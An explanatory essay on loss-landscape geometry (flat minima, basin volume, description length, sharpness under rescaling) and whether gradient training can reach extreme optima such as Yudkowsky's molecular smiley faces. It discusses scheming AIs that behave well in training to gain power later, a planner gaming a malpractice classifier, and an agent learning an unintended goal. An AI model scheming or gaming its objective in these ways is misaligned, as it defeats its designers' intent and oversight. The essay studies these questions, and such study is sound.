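# Flat minima, basin volume and whether gradient training can reach isolated extreme optima

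## The claim and the terms it uses

Edge instantiation is a hypothesised problem in AI safety in which, for most objectives people might give a powerful optimiser, the highest-scoring solution would lie at an extreme edge of the space of solutions. The people who wrote the objective would see that solution as a weird case of what they wanted, or not a case of it at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, is the idea's best-known proponent. One of his examples began as a reply to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile and letting them learn from pictures what a smile is. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would fill everything within its reach with tiny molecular smiley faces.

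The score counts smiles without specifying how large they must be. Smaller faces leave room for more of them, so the score is highest when the faces are the smallest that still count. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. This tendency makes the top-scoring pick odd, whereas a random pick from everything that counts as a smile would be odd only by chance. If someone patches the score, the new top pick will probably be odd too. An *extreme optimum* is a solution with an unusually high objective value that the objective's designers would not recognise as what they meant.

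In Yudkowsky's story, an agent compares outcomes and picks the highest-ranked one. Engineers instead train a neural network by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps, each computed from some examples, until the results are good enough or the budget runs out. No step computes the maximum of the objective over all possible networks, let alone over all possible arrangements of matter, so it is fair to ask whether the location of that maximum matters.

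Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks people rely too much on reasoning from idealised optimisers. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview, he compared it to designing a train by asking what happens as it approaches the speed of light. He expects gradient descent on many data points to shape the motives of real systems in a messy way. He was equally critical of machine learning researchers whose proposals redirect the pressure towards bad outcomes without removing it. Turner makes a related point about reinforcement learning, where the training signal is a reward, in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that the reward changes which computations the network carries out, and he doesn't expect the trained agent to end up valuing the reward for its own sake.

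Some people go further and argue that gradient training settles in wide, high-volume regions of weight space and in practice can't reach solutions that exist only as narrow points of extreme objective value. If they are right, the molecular smiley faces are an extreme optimum of the objective but not much of a danger when training on it.

### Moving through parameter space

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. A complete list of their values is one point in *parameter space*, which has as many dimensions as the network has weights. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model, that means about 31 million dimensions. The *loss* $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ does on its training data, and an objective to maximise becomes a loss when one flips its sign. *Gradient descent* computes the direction in which the loss rises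 fastest and takes a short step the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step length. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the same kind of step but estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

Molecular smiley faces belong to the space of outputs and plans, the things a network might do or recommend, rather than to the space of weights. Ordinary weights can produce a plan that is an extreme outlier among plans, and much of the disagreement is about whether this happens.

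Near a minimum, the curvature of the loss determines how fast it rises. For a small change $\epsilon$ in the weights,

$$L(\theta+\epsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^T\epsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^T H \epsilon$$

where $H$, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum the gradient is zero and only the last term adds anything. The eigenvectors of $H$ pick out perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature in its direction. *Sharpness* is the largest eigenvalue. A *flat minimum* is one around which the loss stays low when the weights change a little.

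The word "basin" has two meanings, which Scherlis and Belrose (2025) separate in a footnote to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. A *low-loss basin* is the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays below a chosen threshold. A *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which training ends in that region, much as a catchment is the land that drains into a lake.

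A small low-loss region can have a large basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. The basin of attraction determines where training ends up, but most volume estimates in this literature measure only the low-loss region. Scherlis and Belrose leave measuring basins of attraction to future work, and say the result would correspond almost exactly to the probability that SGD produces a given behaviour. Hebbar's post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* relies on the assumption that, other things equal, a higher-dimensional set of solutions has a larger basin of attraction. He adds in a footnote that in very small networks the effect was "not at all dominant", for reasons he didn't know.

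### How volume follows from curvature

Take a minimum around which the loss is exactly quadratic, and move a distance $x$ away from it along a direction of curvature $h$. The loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, so it stays within a tolerance $e$ of the minimum as long as

$$|x| \le \sqrt{2e/h}$$

The width of the basin in that direction is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{e/h}$. In $N$ dimensions the low-loss basin is an ellipsoid, and its volume is proportional to the product of the widths:

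$$V \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\frac{e}{h_i}} \;=\; \frac{e^{N/2}}{\sqrt{h_1 h_2 \cdots h_N}}$$

The numbers are so large because volume multiplies the widths in every direction. Suppose one basin is 1% wider than another in each of a million directions. The ratio of their volumes is $1.01^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about $10^{4321}$, although their curvatures differ by only about 2%. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) gives the example of a minimum that is twice as flat, meaning twice as wide, along each of $N$ parameters and so has $2^N$ times the volume.

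Sharpness, defined as the largest single curvature, is a poor guide to this product. If the largest of a million curvatures increases 10,000-fold and the rest stay the same, so does sharpness, but the volume falls only by a factor of 100, which is negligible compared with $10^{4321}$. Sharp minima often have small volumes too, but that depends on the whole spectrum of curvatures and has to be checked.

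The formula gives an infinite width in any direction where the curvature is zero. Minima with such directions are called *degenerate* and need different mathematics. Hebbar points out that sets of equally good solutions generally extend to infinity, so their literal volume means little. One fix is to weight each part of parameter space by the distribution used to initialize the network. *Basin volume* is then the probability that a random initialization falls in the region.

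Scherlis and Belrose estimated that randomly initialized weights have about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of behaving like the trained Pythia 31M, to within 0.01 nats of KL divergence (a measure of how far two networks' predictions differ). Their method tends to underestimate volumes, and they say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. Ordinary training did reach this region, so a tiny volume doesn't by itself show that training can't reach a region, only that random guessing would almost certainly miss it. To draw conclusions about training from volume, one has to compare the volumes of regions where training might equally well have ended.

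### The argument in premises

The case against extreme optima then looks like this:

1. Among solutions with similar loss, training finds each kind roughly in proportion to its volume in parameter space.
2. Extreme optima have tiny volume.
3. A network behaves in an extreme way only if its weights sit at such an optimum.

So extreme optima, and the behaviour that goes with them, are practically unreachable by training.

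This is a reconstruction, assembled from claims that different people make for different purposes.

Premise 1 is the *volume hypothesis*, a name that comes from work by Chiang and colleagues in 2022. It exists in several strengths. In the strongest version that Scherlis and Belrose discuss, training draws from a Bayesian posterior: the chance of ending at given weights depends only on how probable they were at initialization and how well they fit the data. They think this is likely false for real networks. They find it more realistic that the proportionality holds between basins and breaks down inside each one. They also give a more modest version, which starts from an identity. For two regions $A$ and $B$, both of low training loss,

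$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log(\text{volume ratio}) + \log(\text{density ratio})$$

where density means how strongly training has concentrated probability in a region, relative to initialization. The modest hypothesis is that, for suitable choices of $A$ and $B$, the volume term is still the larger of the two at the end of training.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) use "volume hypothesis" for a different claim, that among weights with zero training error, the ones that also do well on new data fill a large volume. They note that other authors define the term differently, and they describe two recent tests of the idea that had opposite results.

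The comparison between $A$ and $B$ requires equally low loss, which is easy to overlook. Scherlis and Belrose impose this requirement because a well-tuned optimiser will bring the loss close to a local minimum, so the density term would otherwise have to become very large as training goes on. But an extreme optimum is by definition a solution with an unusually high objective value. If that objective is the training objective, premise 1 doesn't straightforwardly apply to that solution.

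The Bayesian version is unrealistic, but it shows roughly how much lower a narrow basin's loss must be to make up for its smaller volume. It weights each solution in proportion to $\exp(-L)$, where $L$ is the total loss over the training data. The $10^{4321}$ advantage from the example above disappears if the narrower basin's total loss is lower by about 9,950 nats, which is about 0.01 nats per example over a million training examples. In theory, a narrow basin with a small but consistent advantage in loss could therefore match the weight of a much wider one.

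Fan and colleagues make the closest published statement to premise 2. They trained networks on all 60,000 images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on smaller fractions of it, then compared the resulting minima on the loss landscape of a small fraction. The weights learned from all the data also have low loss on that landscape, and they do far better on new digits than weights learned from the small fraction. But their basins are much smaller, and training on the small fraction never produces anything like them. Fan and colleagues compare these good solutions to needles in a haystack.

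The needles in this experiment are better than the solutions training finds, so they are an awkward fit for a claim about perverse solutions. Applying the result to those requires assuming that perverse high scorers also occupy small basins, which these measurements don't test. Two other findings complicate the premise. Many small basins can add up, so the total volume of a kind of solution matters rather than the size of any one basin. Relative volume also depends on the training data. As Fan and colleagues added data, the other basins shrank faster, so the formerly small region became relatively large and training found it. A change in the training signal might likewise increase the relative volume of an unwanted solution enough for training to find it.

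Premise 3 has no obvious advocate. Ngo comes close to the conclusion without it, arguing from how training shapes motives rather than from volume. But any argument from the geometry of weights to the behaviour of the finished system needs a premise like it. Yudkowsky's account of edge instantiation gives a reason to doubt the premise. His account requires only that one stage of an agent's thinking rank options and choose a very high-ranking one, not that the whole system maximise anything. Weights that implement such a stage could lie in a broad, ordinary basin.

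### What "isolated" can mean

People who make the argument tend to picture extreme optima as isolated. Strictly, an optimum is isolated when no equally good solution lies near it, as with the single lowest point of a bowl. Such optima are unlikely in large networks. If the network outputs one number per training example, each example removes at most one direction in which the weights can move without changing the network's outputs on the training set. With $N$ weights and $k$ examples, Hebbar counts at least $N-k$ such directions at a typical solution.

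More loosely, "isolated" means having a very small low-loss basin. A long, thin thread of equally good solutions is not isolated in the strict sense, though its volume may be tiny. A small volume alone does not prevent training from reaching a solution. In the quadratic bowl, the volume within tolerance $e$ shrinks to zero as $e$ does, but gradient descent from anywhere in the bowl still converges to the minimum if the learning rate is not too large for the curvature.

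An optimum can also be cut off, with high loss all around it. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, looked for this in four small networks trained on MNIST, each with tens of thousands of weights. They trained each network with SGD and with a quasi-Newton method, which uses estimated curvature to choose its direction. Then they searched for low-loss paths between pairs of solutions and recorded the highest loss along each path. The quasi-Newton solutions were farther apart than the SGD solutions, with higher barriers between them. When the quasi-Newton method kept fitting the training data, it reached deeper minima than SGD did.

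That is decent evidence, for networks of this size, that deep and isolated minima exist and that SGD misses them. It also suggests that "gradient training" is too broad a term for the claim, because the quasi-Newton method uses gradients too. The networks at these minima showed ordinary overfitting, with lower loss on the training images and worse results on new ones.

### Where the four views part

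The view that training finds large basins accepts premises 1 and 2, and it needs premise 3 before it has any consequence for behaviour.

A technical objection to premise 2 is that multiplying one layer's weights by some factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor may change most measures of flatness, even though the network still computes exactly the same function. "Tiny" might then describe the particular weights more than the function they compute.

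Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models with degenerate minima, keeps premise 1's emphasis on volume but replaces the calculation behind premise 2, because the product of widths misjudges the volume around such minima. The post *My impression of singular learning theory* summarizes the theory's distinctive claim that volume clusters at singular points as the loss tolerance narrows. It also expresses doubt that SGD is drawn to those points, because no mechanism for this is known.

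The last view rejects premise 3. A network in a broad, unremarkable basin may carry out a *learned search*, a computation that generates options, compares them and picks a high-scoring one. That search could reach extreme solutions whatever path training took through the weights. Belrose and Pope doubt that the result would be sinister. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they imagine a hospital planner that generates many operation plans and picks the one a trained classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. They think a planner that optimized hard for this would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the surgical room constantly and never operate. Such a plan is much tamer than a plot against the hospital, but it is still a fairly clean example of an extreme optimum.

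## The case that training finds large basins

The idea that training should look for wide minima is older than deep learning. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) expected networks at flat minima to do well on new data, because a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe and so corresponds to a simpler network.

### Bits saved per weight

Their argument rests on the minimum description length principle. A dataset can be sent as a model followed by corrections to the model's predictions. Under this principle, the best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest, since a very long model with tiny corrections has probably just stored the data. A trained weight is a real number with endless digits, so the sender has to round it. A few digits are enough near a flat minimum, but many are needed near a sharp one because coarse rounding would ruin the network.

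Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a simple code for this. Suppose a weight must lie between −4 and 4, and training has set it to 1.3. The sender cuts the interval in half, writes one bit to record which half holds the weight, and repeats until every value left in the interval is close enough. If the weight can move by 1 in either direction without harm, three cuts narrow the interval to 1–2, which is enough. If it can only move by 1/64, the sender needs nine cuts and ends up between about 1.297 and 1.313. The flat case has 64 times the tolerance and needs six fewer bits, which is $\log_2 64$.

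Write $\Delta_i$ for the tolerance of weight $i$. Added up over all the weights, the cost is

$$\text{bits} \;\approx\; \text{constant} - \sum_i \log_2 \Delta_i \;=\; \text{another constant} - \log_2 V$$

where $V$ is the volume of the box inside which the network keeps working. So description length is volume by another name. A basin that is 1% wider in each of a million directions saves only 0.014 bits per weight, but that comes to about 14,400 bits in total.

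The accounting also works without boxes. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, noted that a rounded weight costs $-\log p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability assigned to that value. Scherlis and Belrose apply the same idea to a whole region $A$ of acceptable weights. If initialization draws uniformly from a larger region $S$, the full message has length

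$$\log_2\frac{\text{vol}(S)}{\text{vol}(A)} \;+\; \text{average over } A \text{ of } \sum_i -\log_2 p_\theta(x_i)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the network, and the second is the number needed to describe the data given the network's predictions $p_\theta$. A network in a narrower basin takes more bits to describe, so it shortens the total only if its better fit to the data saves more bits than it adds.

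Their estimate for Pythia 31M, one chance in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, converts to about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 per weight, which is more than the 32 bits a computer can use to store a weight. Either the volume estimate is much too low, which is likely given their method, or the initialization distribution is an inefficient code for trained weights. Either way, it would be unwise to treat the figure as the model's true complexity.

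Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote an algorithm, flat minimum search, that adds to the training error a penalty for weights that need high precision. They didn't claim that ordinary training finds flat minima. In one test, networks with 20 hidden units learned from 200 noisy points whether a point's first coordinate was above zero. Because of the noise, no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks with ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor. Ten with the penalty ended at most 0.25 points above it, and each had switched off all but one hidden unit. This is good evidence, on a toy problem, that simpler networks generalize better. But ordinary gradient descent missed the simpler solution, so the result doesn't support the claim that ordinary training finds large basins.

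### Many weights, few functions

The argument starts from the map from parameters to functions. Each setting of the weights computes a function, and many settings compute the same one, but some functions are computed by far more settings than others.

A single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Of these, 12 compute "always 0" and 4 compute "always 1", so a random setting gives a constant function 16 times in 27. If random weights chose evenly among the 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, that would happen only one time in eight. ("Always 0" is more common than "always 1" because ties count as 0.) Eleven other functions, including AND and OR, have one setting each. The remaining three have none. One of them is XOR,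 which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 and which no single neuron of this kind can compute, whatever its weights.

Larger networks show the same preference on a much larger scale. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) found that the probabilities of different functions under random weights vary by orders of magnitude and fall roughly exponentially as the functions get more complex. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found similar decay using other proxies for complexity. They also pushed networks towards a chaotic regime, in which small changes to the input get amplified, and this weakened the preference for simple functions and made generalization worse. This result is stronger evidence that the preference helps networks generalize than a correlation between the two would be.

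Berchenko (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) worked out why such a preference would help. Suppose someone repeatedly draws random weights until a network fits all the training data. If each draw has probability $p$ of giving the true function, the search takes at most about $1/p$ draws on average, so it effectively chooses from about $1/p$ candidates. By standard learning theory, the number of examples needed then grows with $\log(1/p)$, however many weights the network has. A function with $p = 2^{-100}$ would take far too long to find by guessing, but the number of examples needed depends only on the exponent, 100. That exponent is the function's description length in bits, so this is Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument applied to functions rather than to single minima.

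Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this simplicity bias rather than a separate explanation. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the new data, so it can't be determined by measuring the region around the solution's weights. Simplicity bias, by contrast, is a property of the architecture and how the initial weights are drawn. I think they are right, and this matters for extreme optima because whether a solution is what the designers meant also depends on something outside the network.

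### How closely training follows volume

So far none of this involves gradient descent. Random weights favour simple functions, but nobody trains a large network by guessing.

Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed that minima that generalize badly occupy comparatively small regions, which would explain why training seldom ends in one. Mingard and colleagues (2021) argued that SGD behaves much like Bayesian sampling, although Pakman and colleagues point out that the argument needs strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks. Chiang and colleagues named the volume hypothesis a year later and treated SGD's own biases as secondary.

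In the strong, Bayesian version of the argument, the optimiser only has to lower the loss without otherwise favouring some solutions over others. The preference for simple functions comes from the architecture. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to the gradient steps, can in principle sample from the posterior, but it would take unrealistically long to do so.

Scherlis and Belrose, who doubt the strong version, use a small calculation to show how ordinary training departs from the posterior. In a quadratic bowl with curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in another, the posterior is twice as wide in the gentle direction as in the steep one, because width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{h}$, where $h$ is the curvature. If many runs start from a round cloud of points, gradient descent with very small steps shrinks the cloud in each direction as $e^{-ht}$. By $t=3$ the cloud is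 $e^{-3}$ of its original width in the gentle direction and $e^{-12}$ in the steep one, a ratio of about 8,100. Adding noise of equal strength in every direction would eventually restore the posterior, but SGD's noise doesn't, because it is stronger in steeper directions.

This failure happens inside a single basin, so it doesn't rule out their basin version, in which the probability that training ends in a low-loss region is proportional to the initial probability of the larger neighbourhood that contains it. Its meaning depends on what counts as the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is the whole basin of attraction, the claim is true by definition for training without noise, because the chance of ending at the bottom of a basin is the chance of starting in it. The claim is informative about a tiny low-loss region only if the size of that region is a decent guide to the size of its basin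 of attraction.

The choice of optimiser also matters. Adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, tend to lower the loss faster than SGD but often generalize worse. Scherlis and Belrose suggest this is because adaptive methods partly imitate natural gradient descent, which in effect takes its steps in the space of functions. This would partly undo the advantage that simple functions get from being produced by more settings of the weights. If so, the pull towards large volume is weaker under Adam and offers less protection in language models, which developers commonly train with Adam or something close to it.

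### Volume enters arguments about AI risk

Researchers on AI safety forums took up basin size because they wanted to know what kinds of computation training favours. Hebbar's answer was information loss. Suppose a network discards whatever distinguishes two training examples at some early layer. From then on it treats them identically, so the two examples place the same constraint on all the later weights, and more directions remain free. Bushnaq and co-authors connected the breadth of a basin to the number and size of the independent features a network computes. The mathematics is easy to see when the output is a weighted sum of features $f_i(x)$ and the loss is squared error:

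$$H_{ij} = 2 \times \text{average of } f_i(x)\,f_j(x)$$

A feature with large values makes the loss steep in the direction of its weight. Two identical features create a flat direction, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Steepness therefore depends on the features, and since a feature can serve good or bad goals, we can't infer from it which goals a network will have.

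The dispute about counting arguments extended the discussion to goals. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses the worry that training might produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. The argument is that many different ulterior goals would give a schemer a reason to behave well, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score highly. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

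Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parody that wrongly predicts that trained networks will overfit. It relies on the fact that many more functions fit the training data and fail on everything else than fit the data and generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems, even though nearly all the functions that get those problems right do badly on others. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, there are around $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions that get all 992 right.

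Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers to do badly on held-out data, and found many settings of the weights with near-perfect training accuracy and under 53% test accuracy, where chance was 50%. Most of these lay close to the solution that SGD found, which scored 98.5%. Huang and colleagues' volume proposal would explain why SGD missed them. But the published essay mostly argues against the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favours any of them. A reader of a draft commented on the essay that the draft had made a more specific complaint, that counting arguments count functions when they ought to count settings of the weights.

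In reply, one commenter objected that Carlsmith explains the strict counting argument without endorsing it. Carlsmith said he found a hazier version more persuasive, in which the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there are many ways to end up with one. He also asked how Belrose and Pope would reason about a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. It seems sensible to spread suspicion across the residents, even though nobody picked the murderer at random.

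Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, including all the ways to fill in the bits that do nothing. He argued that simple functions then have the most programs, so the parody fails, but that the same method can still favour schemers. With made-up numbers, suppose the simplest aligned goal takes 100 bits to specify, and any particular long-term goal takes 140. If 60 of those 140 bits are enough to make the goal long-term and the other 80 can be anything, there are $2^{80}$ such goals. Each has probability $2^{-140}$, so together they have probability $2^{-60}$, far more than the aligned goal's $2^{-100}$.

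One of the essay's authors answered that there is no reason to expect such reasoning about programs to carry over to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that he had no airtight argument about neural networks, and said he would be happy to count over the actual parameter space if anyone understood it well enough. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought there was a sound version of the argument based on compression or singular learning theory. A defender of the essay accepted that solutions could be weighted by the distribution used to initialize the network, but wouldn't call that a counting argument.

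By this point the two sides nearly agree about what to measure. They disagree about which behaviours would have the larger volume, and neither side had measured this for goals. A later comment gives a small piece of evidence on how goals generalize. A reinforcement learning agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of a game level learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix this. Many stranger rules would also have fitted the new episodes, so it is mildly encouraging that the agent learned the intended one. But the first result shows that training can settle on an unintended rule that is simple and fits the data.

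### From bad generalization to extreme optima

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a counting argument as reasoning that because a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect Xs unless there is a strong reason to expect Ys. The volume case against extreme optima has the same form, with volume in place of number. People who reject counting arguments for AI catastrophe should therefore be careful about accepting this one as reassurance.

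In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein among so many useless ones. The protein that detects green light would be very unlikely to arise from scratch, but it's about 96% similar to the one that detects red, so evolution could get from one to the other in small steps. Whether there is a path uphill matters far more than the size of the space. Gyges directs this argument at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that expects advanced AI to kill everyone, but it applies equally to the claim that training can't reach an extreme optimum because its volume is tiny.

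The volume argument is best supported for solutions that generalize badly. Scherlis and Belrose estimated smaller volumes for a network deliberately trained to generalize badly, and the description-length argument gives a reason to expect this. Such a network has to classify the training images correctly and other images incorrectly, and storing all those exceptions takes precise weights. The same reasoning applies to extreme optima only if they are also complex, by whatever measure of complexity the architecture builds in.

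It isn't obvious that extreme optima are isolated. "Make as many smiles as possible" is a short instruction. Making it acceptable takes extra bits to specify the size of the smiles, whose faces they are on and whether those people are happy. An extreme optimum also doesn't have to generalize badly in the statistical sense. A system that produces molecular smiley faces would still score well on new cases if the same flawed counter scored them.

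Belrose and Pope give two reasons to think that scheming in particular is complex. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would do poorly at long chains of if-then reasoning, and that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must switch abruptly once it sees a chance to escape. The second reason doesn't apply to a system that always pushes up the same score in the same way. The first applies to any capable planner, including one with good goals, so if developers train for tasks that require long-term planning, the network needs that complexity anyway. The only remaining difference in complexity is the length of the objective, and the extreme objective may well be shorter than the intended one.

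## The objection that sharpness depends on how a network is written

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the tolerance of each weight depends partly on how one writes the solution down, although the description-length argument treats it as a property of the solution.

A network with two weights is enough to see the problem. It multiplies its input by $w_1$ and the result by $w_2$, and it ought to return the input unchanged. Let the loss be

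$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$$

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum, and the Hessian there is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The sharpness, which is the larger eigenvalue, is therefore 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$, even though the two networks compute the same function and so will do equally well on any data.

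The difference arises because the first weight multiplies any change in the second. Adding 0.01 to the second weight at $(1, 1)$ changes the product to 1.01. The same addition at $(10, 0.1)$ changes it to 1.1, which makes the loss 100 times higher than at $(1, 1)$.

Dinh and colleagues argued against the idea that flatness explains why networks generalize. Their construction also casts doubt on the claim that extreme optima are sharp or have small basins, since the same behaviour might be sharp when the network is written one way and flat when it is written another.

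### Rescaling larger networks

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing all the weights in the next layer by $\alpha$ therefore gives the same function. The curvatures within the first layer fall by a factor of $\alpha^2$, and those within the second rise by the same factor. A suitable $\alpha$ can turn any minimum with some curvature into an equivalent one that is as sharp as one likes.

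Raising a single curvature hardly affects volume, but in deeper networks Dinh and colleagues can raise many at once. If the Hessian has $r$ non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has $n_{\min}$ weights, some equivalent network has at least $r - n_{\min}$ eigenvalues above any chosen level. They conjecture that this could be most of the eigenvalues in a deep, thin network.

The objection also applies to sharpness measures that don't use the Hessian, such as the one in Keskar and colleagues (2017), which is the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Shrinking the first layer until all of it lies within that distance of zero defeats this measure, because the neighbourhood then includes a network whose first layer is zero and which gives the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues couldn't find a similar trick against another version of the measure, which takes the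 highest loss only within a random subspace.

One can also rescale each hidden unit separately. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes this for networks with one hidden layer, where $m$ hidden units allow $m$ independent rescalings. The weights of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can be changed in far more ways without affecting the output. Attention layers contain pairs of weight matrices that affect the output only through their product, so one can insert any invertible matrix between the two and cancel it with its inverse. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate in *Hide & Seek* that these symmetries make $2d^2$ of the $4d^2$ weights redundant in a layer made of four $d \times d$ matrices.

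A more general version of the objection does not depend on symmetry. One can write the same family of functions with different parameters, and a smooth change of parameters can stretch the landscape in one place and squeeze it in another. Weight normalization, a change of parameters used in practice, replaces a weight vector $w$ with a length $s$ and a vector $v$ whose own length does not affect the function. Rescaling $v$ can therefore make the landscape arbitrarily flat or sharp in $v$.

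### Whether volume escapes

In the two-weight network, volume seems less sensitive than sharpness to rescaling the weights. Suppose the product of the weights must stay within 0.1 of 1, and only one weight moves at a time. At $(1, 1)$, each weight can move by 0.1. At $(10, 0.1)$, the first can move by 1 and the second by 0.01. The product of the two tolerances is 0.01 at both points, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's code would use the same total number of bits.

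But this works only because there is one weight on each side. If the two layers have $n_1$ and $n_2$ weights, rescaling by $\alpha$ multiplies the volume of any region by

$$\alpha^{\,n_1 - n_2}$$

A network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units, 10 outputs and no bias terms has 100,352 weights in the first layer and 1,280 in the second. Multiplying the first-layer weights by 1.01 and dividing the second-layer weights by 1.01 increases the volume of a region of weight space by a factor of $1.01^{99{,}072}$, or about $10^{428}$, without changing the functions that the networks in it compute.

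Fan and colleagues measured the volume of the region that can be reached from a minimum in a straight line before the loss gets too high. They showed by integration that in the two-weight network this region has the same area at every minimum, and left open whether that holds in higher dimensions. Under layer rescaling, the volume stays the same only if the layers have equal numbers of weights. Rescaling maps straight lines to straight lines, so it carries the region around one minimum exactly onto the region around the other and changes its volume by the factor above.

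Their experiments mostly avoid the problem by making each random change proportional to the size of the weights in its layer or filter. They also repeated the MNIST measurements without this correction and found the same trends, with more variation between runs. So their comparisons are probably not an artefact of layer scale, at least in those networks.

The problem gets worse if the volume includes every low-loss point connected to the minimum, not only those reachable in a straight line. In the two-weight network, the low-loss region is a strip between two curves. The part between $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 = 2$ has area $0.2 \ln 2$, or about 0.14, and each further doubling of $w_1$ adds the same area, so the total is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the low-loss region has infinite volume at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as neither layer is all zeros.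 Under the literal definition, then, no such minimum has a small volume.

Weighting by the initialization distribution, the usual remedy for infinite volumes, also works here. If both weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, about 2.7% of draws give a product within 0.1 of 1. The far ends of the strip add almost nothing, because the initialization density is about $2 \times 10^{21}$ times lower at $(10, 0.1)$ than at $(1, 1)$. Only about 0.2% of draws give a product within 0.1 of 3, so "multiply by 3" is a rarer function than "multiply by 1".

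Rescaling can't change either percentage, because it only moves a network within its own strip. The rescaling objection therefore doesn't apply to weighted volume if one adds up the volume for all the ways of writing a function. Weighted volume still depends on the architecture and the initialization.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

Other researchers have tried to repair sharpness itself. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes each weight in proportion to its size. Near a minimum, the worst case within radius $\rho$ is approximately

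$$\frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\!\left(H \odot |w||w|^T\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. In the two-weight network, every entry of the matrix in brackets becomes 1. Its largest eigenvalue is therefore 2 at $(1, 1)$, at $(10, 0.1)$ and at every other minimum.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues showed in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) that the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers also leave adaptive sharpness unchanged. But adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. When the classifier already gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs lowers both the usual loss and the sharpness without changing any classification. The researchers therefore also computed a version that first puts the outputs on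 a standard scale.

Petzka and colleagues (2021) split the gap between training and test performance into two parts. One depends on how representative the training data are, and the other on how well the network tolerates changes to its internal features. The second part led them to relative flatness, a measure that doesn't change when one rescales layers or individual neurons.

Neither method was designed for the full symmetry of attention. Da Silva and colleagues instead treat all the weight settings that a symmetry connects as a single point. In the two-weight network, each curve of constant product becomes a point, leaving a line of possible products. They then measure how much the loss can rise within a given distance in the collapsed space, following its shortest paths (geodesics). Adaptive sharpness is a first approximation to this measure, called geodesic sharpness.

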